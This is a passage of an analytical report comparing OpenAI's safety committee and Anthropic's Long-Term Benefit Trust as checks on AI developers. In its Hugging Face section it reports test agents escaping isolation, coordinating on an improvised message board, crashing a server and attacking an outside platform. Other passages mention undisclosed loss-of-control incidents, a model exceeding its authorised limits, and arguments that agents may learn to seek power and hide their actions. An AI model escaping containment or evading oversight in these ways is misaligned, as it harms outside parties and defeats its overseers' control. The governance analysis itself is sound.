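Six of the committee's nine members worked for OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The other three were outside directors, Bret Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman. The five employees other than Altman knew the models better than any outsider could, but they would have been judging their own teams' work in front of their chief executive. The committee could only make recommendations, so it could not have blocked a decision even if every member had objected.

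The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety and security processes. One of its recommendations was independent governance, which the full board accepted. Altman and the five managers gave up their seats, and Kolter, the machine learning professor from Carnegie Mellon, became chair. A committee made up mostly of insiders had thus proposed replacing itself with one that had none. Hermalin and Weisbach's model would predict the opposite for a chief executive as strong as Altman was that year. Public criticism after the May resignations may partly explain the difference.

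According to OpenAI, company leaders would brief the new version of the committee on the safety evaluations of every major release, and the committee would get regular reports on current and future models and on monitoring after release. It had already looked at the safety criteria and test results for o1, which OpenAI released that month. It was also to approve a new framework setting out what a model must pass before launch.

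OpenAI announced that the committee, "along with the full board", would have the power to delay a release, but did not make clear whether the committee could act alone. The directors had set out the committee's authority in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI did not publish.

### The terms that two attorneys general obtained

OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were in a position to object. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, that means all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked on it with her California counterpart,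 Rob Bonta.

A year later OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit, which became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It alone appoints the company's directors.

Both attorneys general made commitments about the committee a condition of not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, contains these terms:

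- The committee belongs to the Foundation. It oversees and reviews safety and security practices across OpenAI "with respect to model development and deployment".
- It can order safeguards, or stop a release altogether, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The Foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The attorney general receives a copy.
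- On safety and security issues, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation and cannot be a director of the company. The chair may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, along with anything else they get about the safety and security of AI.
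- Within a year, at least one "current" Foundation director besides the chair must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

The committee's most important gain is the power to set stricter requirements than OpenAI's own thresholds. Without it, management could answer an objection by pointing out that the model had passed its tests. The memorandum gives this power to the committee without mentioning the full board. It describes the power as one the committee already had, which may be true, but California can now go to court over it.

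The scope of the approval right is much less clear, because the contract behind it is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that has followed the restructuring closely, notes that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. The coalition could not tell, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon earlier that year. It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. The phrase "model development" suggests that it can, but the strongest measure named in the memorandum is halting a release.

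### Who can replace the members

The memorandum protects the committee's powers better than it protects the committee's members. It names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring, and Delaware's version adds the word "initially". Neither version gives him a fixed term or limits the grounds for replacing him. Schuett and colleagues wanted ethics boards to have this kind of protection.

The Foundation's directors presumably have the power to replace Kolter, since the committee is part of their board. In the summer of 2026 there were ten of them, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company, according to Not For Private Gain. One of the ten was Altman, the company's chief executive. If the committee angered management, he and eight of his fellow company directors would be among those deciding on its membership.

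The other three members named in 2024, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, were among those eight. The memorandum requires them to disregard stockholders' interests when they consider safety questions. Directors on both boards must take annual training on these duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. These overlapping roles make Kolter's separate seat, the only one among the four, more valuable, though they don't prove that anyone has voted against their conscience.

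Critics doubted from the start that the Foundation would use its control. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The coalition Not For Private Gain was less dismissive in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan, mainly because of the rules on safety decisions.

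### Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later joined the US government's AI testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

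In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, figures he described as subjective. He argued that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, which could speed up progress so much that nobody has time to make the results safe. He also argued that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they do, and that recent incidents suggested this danger was more than theoretical.

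Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it responded well to the challenge, and because the committee needed expertise. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify from outside.

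The OpenAI Foundation said in its announcement that Christiano, in his government job as a senior technical adviser, will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The announcement does not bar him from any of the committee's decisions. The recusals protect the government's tests from a conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with them.

He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he and Kolter are the two Foundation directors without a seat on that board. This seems to satisfy Delaware, which asked for two such directors within a year. California's memorandum is less clear, because a "current" director could mean someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025.

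Christiano's independence resembles that of the printers' union officers, who could go back to their trade after losing an election. He has another job and a reputation that does not depend on OpenAI, and people would notice if he resigned in protest. He can also see what is missing from an evaluation report, so the committee no longer has to rely on Kolter alone for that.

### How information reaches the committee

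The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, does the detailed work below the committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main policy on dangerous capabilities, it determines which threats matter, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leaders then decide whether to release the model, and the directors can reverse their decision. By the time a model reaches Kolter's committee, staff have written the assessment and managers have accepted it. Galbraith described the same sequence in large companies.

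The advisory group's position has become less certain. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB-53 and with European rules. Not For Private Gain notes that the new policy leaves out the advisory group's duties and mostly concerns models that OpenAI releases to the public. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new policy, but OpenAI could presumably abandon the older one, the only one that includes those duties, at less legal risk.

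OpenAI does not seem to have published who sits on the Mission Advisory Council or what powers it has. In October 2026, three dismissed researchers addressed a letter to the council, the committee and the advisory group, and described all three as having oversight responsibility for safety.

The committee also depends on safety staff lower in the company, and OpenAI has reorganised them repeatedly. After closing its Superalignment team, OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team in late 2024. That team had advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for very capable AI. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, testified that she left at the end of that year after OpenAI disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News. In early 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, whose job was to keep the company's work tied to its stated purpose.

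Kolter gave a calmer account in court in May 2026. He testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in teams for evaluations and guardrails, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He also said that other teams had taken over some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

With 200 people to consult, the committee can almost certainly find someone to ask about a test result. The closures probably affected what it learns about broader questions. AGI Readiness could ask whether the company was ready for what it planned to build, whereas most of the remaining teams that Kolter listed work on particular models and the rules for them. Leike's complaint about computing power was also about a broader problem. A committee that meets mainly to review releases might never hear such a complaint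 unless a senior person raises it.

The committee's members are part-time directors and, as far as outsiders can tell, have no staff of their own to investigate for them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the ones it announced work on grants and general operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The committee's formal position is much stronger. Under California's memorandum, the company must supply the Foundation with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if they disagree about the amount, the Foundation's board decides. That board could therefore give Kolter a team of auditors of the kind Schuett proposed, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

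### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee has used its powers is Kolter's sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, that this had also held up a model, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony from the transcript of 12 May 2026 and calls it encouraging.

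Kolter testified in court that the committee had delayed OpenAI's models, and no other AI safety committee's chair is known to have given such testimony about their own company. This counts against the idea that management controls the committee completely, and Kolter was still in his post when Christiano arrived four months later. But he did not say which models were delayed, for how long or what the committee was worried about. The delays could have been as minor as a week's wait for a missing test or as serious as holding back a flagship product for two months while a competitor released one.

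The absence of pushback is also hard to interpret. Management may have accepted that the committee was entitled to object, which is how a veto should work, or the delays may have been too minor for anyone to mind. If Kolter's account is complete, management may not have disliked these judgements much, which would make them a weak test of the committee's independence.

### The Hugging Face breach

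In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI was supposed to have cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. Not For Private Gain's chronology shows several points at which somebody could have stopped the test:

- Since 12 May, agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed but did not understand what it meant.
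- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later.
- The following weekend, the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

Employees made each of these decisions. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes, and Not For Private Gain lists this among the questions OpenAI should answer. After the breach, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. That is the clearest public mention of the committee in connection with the breach.

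The committee's briefings centered on major releases, but the breach happened while OpenAI was testing unreleased models. Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 in India had exposed a similar gap in the Deployment Safety Board's oversight four years earlier. Even a committee with an effective veto over launches may not learn about a dangerous experiment until it is over.

On 16 November 2026, Bonta, who had negotiated the memorandum, sued OpenAI and the Foundation, the committee's parent, over the breach. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. Bonta is seeking court orders and civil penalties under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In CBS News'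 *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson replied that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has found.

The court has not tested these allegations, but the gap between 80 and 27 raises the question of how many incidents the committee knew about. If Kolter and his colleagues knew of all 80, they allowed the testing to continue for some time. If they knew only what the public knew, management had kept most of the problem from the people responsible for overseeing it. The lawsuit may reveal the answer, because lawyers can demand minutes and briefing papers that OpenAI would probably not publish voluntarily.

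### The pauses and the Astra models

OpenAI stopped or slowed its own work several times in the months after the breach. In August it announced that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It required its strictest security for any work involving the model and kept many training and evaluation jobs on hold until they met the new standard. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI's posts, as Not For Private Gain quotes them, describe all this as the company's decision.

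The release of Astra should have involved the committee more than any other decision that year. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that the model had critical cyber capabilities, and AFP reported that the company began offering it to selected customers two days later. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set out no safeguards for models at this level but said it would add them before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain found in its audit that OpenAI had not done so and was working out its protections as it went along.

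OpenAI had said in 2024 that the committee would approve the safety framework for launches, and had promised California that it would have a right of approval over safety decisions. So the committee presumably either approved the release of a model for which the framework had no standard, or took no part. It may have had good reasons to approve, since OpenAI restricted access and added isolated test environments, monitoring and stronger protection for the model. But there seems to be no published vote, opinion or set of conditions from the committee, so outsiders can only guess at its role in the year's most consequential release.

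In September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman, in an essay of 30 November, presented the pause as OpenAI's choice, made for safety and security despite a real competitive disadvantage. Late in September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These public accounts present both decisions as the company's own.

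No public evidence shows that Christiano was responsible for these last two decisions, although both came within three weeks of his appointment. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, including another escape by one of its agents and an investigation by Bonta's office. The committee may still have played a part, since companies usually announce decisions in management's name, and Kolter's two delays were unknown until a lawyer asked him about them.

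The pauses show that OpenAI's management was prepared to give up time and money for safety in the autumn of 2026. This makes the committee harder to assess, because outsiders could see its independence only if it refused when management wanted to go ahead. There is no public record of that in any of these cases.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their work covered the subjects the committee most needed to hear about. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also taken part in the investigation. Both worked on monitorability, the extent to which people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning, and Korbak had studied why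 monitorability had declined in Astra-class models. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

They had also been outspoken. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes an earlier post by Korbak, who wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

On 8 October the three published their letter to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to honor its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to keep its models monitorable, and to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also asked the recipients to share the letter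 widely within OpenAI.

The letter answers some of the accusations in detail. Korbak maintained that he had followed the policies in force when he dealt with METR, while OpenAI was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He wrote that board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox. She explained that she had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT staff to end it, and had reported the mistake within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about Astra's design to the press.

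OpenAI answered the next day in a note from its research leaders, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

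Outsiders can't determine who is right. OpenAI has not described the further breach, so the researchers can't rebut the allegation and nobody else can assess it. The researchers' account is more specific, but they are defending their reputations, and Korbak is inferring from what he was told that his warnings about monitorability led to his dismissal. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Both sides might be partly right, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it.

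The committee learns about problems from company leaders and the safety teams, so the effect of the departures on other staff matters more to it than whether OpenAI was justified. An employee who has watched three colleagues leave, with no public explanation of what was and wasn't allowed, has less reason to volunteer bad news in either case. The memorandum gives Kolter access to meetings and documents but does not protect employees who come to him. Boeing's certifying staff had similarly little protection from their managers.

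One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR among four outside groups that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

The committee does not appear to have publicly answered the letter by December 2026. Kolter and Christiano may have replied privately or questioned management about the dismissals, and employment disputes give directors good legal reasons not to comment. The research leaders' note was therefore the main public answer, although the researchers had written to the committee because it was supposed to oversee management.

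## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) itself, whereas OpenAI's safety committee got its strongest powers from two attorneys general. Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and in 2021 they wrote an early version of the trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the documents for the company's Series A funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic revised the legal design and looked for members, and it announced the trust in 2023.

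The trust elects directors, who oversee the managers who review models and approve releases. It has no direct role in either task, so it affects safety decisions only if the directors it elects learn about a problem in time and are willing to overrule management.

### How the trust works

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated purpose. That purpose, like the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. An ordinary trust, by contrast, holds property for particular people, who can sue trustees who neglect their interests.

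The lawyers who drafted the arrangement for the company, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain its main parts:

1. Anthropic's charter created a special class of stock, Class T, which only the trust holds. The stock is worth very little money. It lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors, and requires the company to tell the trust in advance about certain major decisions.
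2. Five trustees decide how to vote the stock. They own no part of Anthropic, and it pays them only for their time.
3. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen new ones, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views.
4. Trustees serve one-year terms, so that their colleagues regularly reconsider whether they should stay.
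5. The number of directors the trust elects rises from one of five to two and then three, as time passes or as Anthropic reaches certain fundraising targets.

When Anthropic announced the trust, it gave two reasons for this slow start. The first was that a young company often works best with few people involved in its decisions, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow. The second was that the delay would let the company correct an experimental structure.

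The appointment rule protects independence better than the rules at most of the bodies described so far. At DeepMind Health, the head of the division under review could reject any new reviewer, whereas Anthropic's management only has a right to be heard. The one-year terms are a weakness, because the trustees can decline to renew a difficult colleague's term without giving a reason.

The trustees may ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. At OpenAI, Kolter automatically receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive. The trustees' right to ask is weaker, because they have to know that a document exists before they can request it.

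### The trustees and their fields

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic chooses Jason Matheny (public policy and national security), Kanika Bahl (global development), Neil Buddy Shah (global health, chair), Paul Christiano (AI alignment) and Zach Robinson (nonprofit management) | Matheny, Bahl, Shah, Christiano, Robinson |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | Bahl, Shah, Christiano, Robinson |
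| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | Bahl, Shah, Robinson |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine (national security) joins | Bahl, Shah, Robinson, Fontaine |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (law and international affairs) joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke (economics) joins | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar, Bernanke |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke |
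| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs (physics) joins | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke, Stubbs |

Christiano was the only founding trustee who worked on AI alignment research. He left Anthropic's trust to join the US government's AI testing body, and in 2026 he joined OpenAI's committee. Nobody with a similar background has replaced him on the trust. Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only remaining founding trustee.

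The trust has not had all five members since Matheny left. It had only three for over a year after Christiano left, and again in the late summer of 2026. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, wondered whether investors had used their powers to shrink it. *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, UA.News' summary of a Fortune report, says that Stubbs filled one of two vacant seats, so investors apparently had not. No fifth trustee appears to have joined by December.

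Kingston thought the trustees in office before Stubbs arrived covered foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well, but loss of control over AI much less well. He noted that Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. So a trustee can take the danger seriously without having studied it, but such a trustee will find it harder to judge Anthropic's evidence about a particular model.

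thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". That may suit its main task, because people who have run large institutions are probably better at choosing directors than most AI researchers would be. Stubbs may help with the evidence. He is an experimental physicist, belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence technology, and has written about how hard it is to reproduce research that uses AI.

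Cuéllar's departure raises a different problem. In August, after about seven months as a trustee, he left to run Anthropic's global affairs. He now reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and chair of its board, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (2026). As a trustee, he had helped choose the directors who oversee her.

The rule against holding shares doesn't cover future employment, so a trustee who wants to work for Anthropic has a reason to avoid annoying its executives. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee because he hoped for a job, but a waiting period of a year or two would weaken that incentive.

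### When the trust could elect directors and when it did

| Stage | When the trust could act | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|---|
| One director | 2023 | Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, joined in May 2024 |
| Two directors | Date not established | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joined in May 2025 |
| A majority | Possibly November 2024, and 2027 at the latest | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026 |

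Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years, so it met the deadline more than a year early. However, the trust could probably have acted earlier. According to the online Longterm Wiki, the trust had the right to fill three of five seats in November 2024, although the site checked this claim and could not verify it. The date is plausible, since some of the milestones depended on fundraising and Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the year to May 2024. If it is right, the trust waited 17 months to use its right to a majority.

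The delay in choosing directors is weak evidence that management influenced the trust, because good directors are hard to find and only three trustees were looking for much of that time. Still, Anthropic released several generations of models while the trust had chosen fewer directors than it was entitled to.

It is also unclear how Anthropic counted the trust's majority. On 14 April 2026, the company announced that directors appointed by the trust now held most of the board's seats. The board had seven members, so a majority required four trust appointees. R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) notes that the company had publicly credited the trust with only three appointments: Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan.

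The other four directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela; Yasmin Razavi, an investor; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had joined in February. Kingston first guessed that Liddell was the trust's fourth director, although Anthropic had not said so when it announced his appointment. After another reader corrected him, he thought the company was more likely counting Daniela Amodei.

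The announcement would have been formally true whether the trust's fourth director was Liddell or Daniela Amodei. With Liddell, all four would have been outsiders, but Amodei was the company's president and could hardly be expected to vote independently of management.

The trust's majority on the board lasted 38 days. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, leaving six directors, of whom the trust had appointed at most three. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* listed the same six in November.

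Narasimhan's appointment also suited Anthropic commercially, because the company was expanding in healthcare and drug development, and his career has been in both. He has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows an industry in which a product can't be sold until a regulator has seen the evidence. His appointment fits Hermalin and Weisbach's account of how successful chief executives get friendlier directors, but he would also be a sensible choice for a fully independent trust.

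### Who can override the trust

The most common criticism of the trust is that stockholders can take away its powers. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes to it. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

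Anthropic calls this last route a "failsafe". When it announced the trust, the company said few people get a structure like this right on the first try, so somebody had to be able to fix it. It also said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. The announcement did not give the percentages, and Anthropic did not publish the full trust agreement, so outsiders could not verify the company's claim that the threshold was high.

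The certificate of incorporation that Anthropic had to file in Delaware settled part of the argument. It confirms that the trust's right to elect directors is in the company's charter, so management can't simply withdraw it. It also lists how many shares the company created in each funding round, but not who owns them, and some investors held shares without votes. Even someone who knew the exact threshold could therefore not work out which investors would have to cooperate to reach it.

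Critics also worried about who can sue the trustees. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue on their own behalf, so the agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. This is probably less alarming than it sounds, because they should be able to win only if the trustees break the trust's own rules. The more serious gap is that if the trustees failed to protect the public, the company and its investors would be the ones with a clear right to sue. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, rests on promises that California's attorney general can enforce.

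When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, he told all of them that it could not. The failsafe reassures investors by helping to make that answer believable, but it also worries critics because it makes the trust a weaker check.

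By 2026 the power to override the trust may have shifted mainly to insiders, the people the trust is supposed to check. According to thezvi's reading of the share-offering prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule it. Fried and Reiter had described the override as a kill switch for investors. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's founders and staff could defeat the trustees by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign before the directors reversed Altman's dismissal.

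### What the 2026 prospectus changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record raised about $81 billion at $83 a share, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The prospectus describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total |
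| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | The same matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing the trust's directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | Almost nothing |

The founders' power comes from a single Class F share. As Financial Express explains, each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses it, so four of the seven can decide most shareholder votes. The figures for their ordinary shares suggest that the founders own about a tenth of Anthropic. Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce their 50.1% of the vote.

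A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The special vote starts to expire when only two founders or successors remain. After that, the board will divide into three groups that face election in different years, which makes a quick takeover harder. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

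Until then, the founders' majority protects Anthropic from outside shareholders who might want it to spend less on safety. It also removes the threat of a hostile bidder, on which Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift depends. But if the founders came to believe that a risky release was necessary to keep up with competitors, ordinary shareholders could not outvote them, and it would be up to the directors, including those chosen by the trust, to object.

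The prospectus also describes a safety and risk committee of the board. Its members are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. Neither is an Anthropic employee or an AI researcher. OpenAI's comparable committee has two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano. Narasimhan has seen how a drug company tests its products and might ask good questions about procedure, but he also has a large company to run.

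Press accounts of the filing mention no power for this committee to delay a release or order more safeguards. It may have such power, or it may only report to the full board. The committee has two members, so if one is busy, leaves or defers to management, only the other is left to provide independent oversight.

Another board committee, for nominations and governance, includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to consist of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board, so Amodei may legally sit on the committee.

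### How a vote would turn on the seventh director

Accounts of the prospectus differ on how many directors the trust controls. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust's share elects four of the seven directors. The Straits Times gives the same number and says the founders and Class A shareholders elect the Amodeis and a third director whom the company had not yet named.

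The trust fills only three of Anthropic's seven board seats on its own, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-written summary of a CTV News report. Shareholders elect three other directors, and the trust nominates the seventh. But nobody can appoint or remove the seventh director without the consent of the nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

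Suppose an Anthropic director proposes a three-month delay to a new model that would bring in a lot of money. If the three directors elected by the trust are in favour and the three elected by shareholders are against, the result depends on the seventh director and on who controls that seat.

| Seventh director | If the trust controls the seat alone | If the committee must consent |
|---|---|---|
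| Votes to delay | The delay passes, 4 to 3 | The delay passes, 4 to 3 |
| Votes with management | The delay fails, but the trust can replace the director and have the board vote again | The delay fails, and the director stays unless the committee agrees to a removal |
| Seat is empty | The vote is tied until the trust fills the seat | The vote is tied for as long as the committee rejects the trust's nominees |

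A tied board vote on delaying a model's release would usually favour management, because the proposal would fail and staff could release the model as planned. If Anthropic's rules required the board to approve the release, however, a tie would stop it.

A vote to dismiss Dario Amodei would run into the same problem. The trust can't dismiss a chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It has to persuade or replace its directors, who then have to win a vote. With sole control of four seats, the trustees could get him dismissed if they were determined enough. With three seats and a shared fourth, they would need the support of a director whom the founders had approved.

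The account with the consent rule is more likely correct, because thezvi read the filing and describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. The two accounts would be consistent if the fourth seat formally belonged to the trust but came with this condition, and a short news report could easily have left it out.

Under the consent rule, the trust nominates the seventh director and the founders can veto the nominee. Both sides would therefore have to accept the same person, probably a respected outsider without strong views. This director would be unusually secure, since neither the trust nor the founders could remove them alone. That security could make them the most independent member of the board, but it also means the trust could not count on their vote.

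The consent rule would have left the trust with less power than originally planned. In 2023 the trust's lawyers described a right to elect three of five directors outright, enough to win any vote. Under the consent rule, it can elect three of seven outright. Anthropic presented Narasimhan's arrival as giving the trust a majority. Within months, the company had proposed terms that made that majority depend on a committee that included the company's president.

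The public record doesn't show whether the trustees agreed to the new rule. If the trust already had the right to elect a majority of the board by then, the directors and trustees could no longer change its powers between themselves. In that case, either the trustees and stockholders agreed to the rule together, or a supermajority of stockholders imposed it. If the trustees agreed, they gave up some of their own power, possibly for a good reason such as a stable listing. If the stockholders overruled them, the critics were right about the failsafe.

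It is also unclear who would hold the trust's seats. If nobody had left the board when the new terms took effect, and the shareholders' third director was new to the board, the trust's four directors would have been Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and Razavi. But Razavi joined the board to represent investors. She might vote to delay a model, but safety advocates would be unlikely to choose her for that purpose.

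### The trust's part in safety decisions

The trust gives advice as well as electing directors. When Anthropic appointed Bernanke, it said the trustees advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, particularly about the risks of AI and its effects on society. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic gave it a role in rare, extreme cases, for example by making sure that leaders have a reason to test a model for catastrophic risks before they try to be first to market. The trust was not to be involved in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

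Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's main document on catastrophic risk, also required the board to consult the trust before approving changes. This let the trustees object in private but did not give them a vote.

The trust may also be able to request external review of the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, lists this right, but that is weak evidence for an important power. If the trust has this right, it would partly make up for the lack of an AI safety researcher among the trustees, because they could ask an outside expert to read a report that they could not judge themselves. The review would only inform the trustees, who would still have to convince the directors in order to stop a release.

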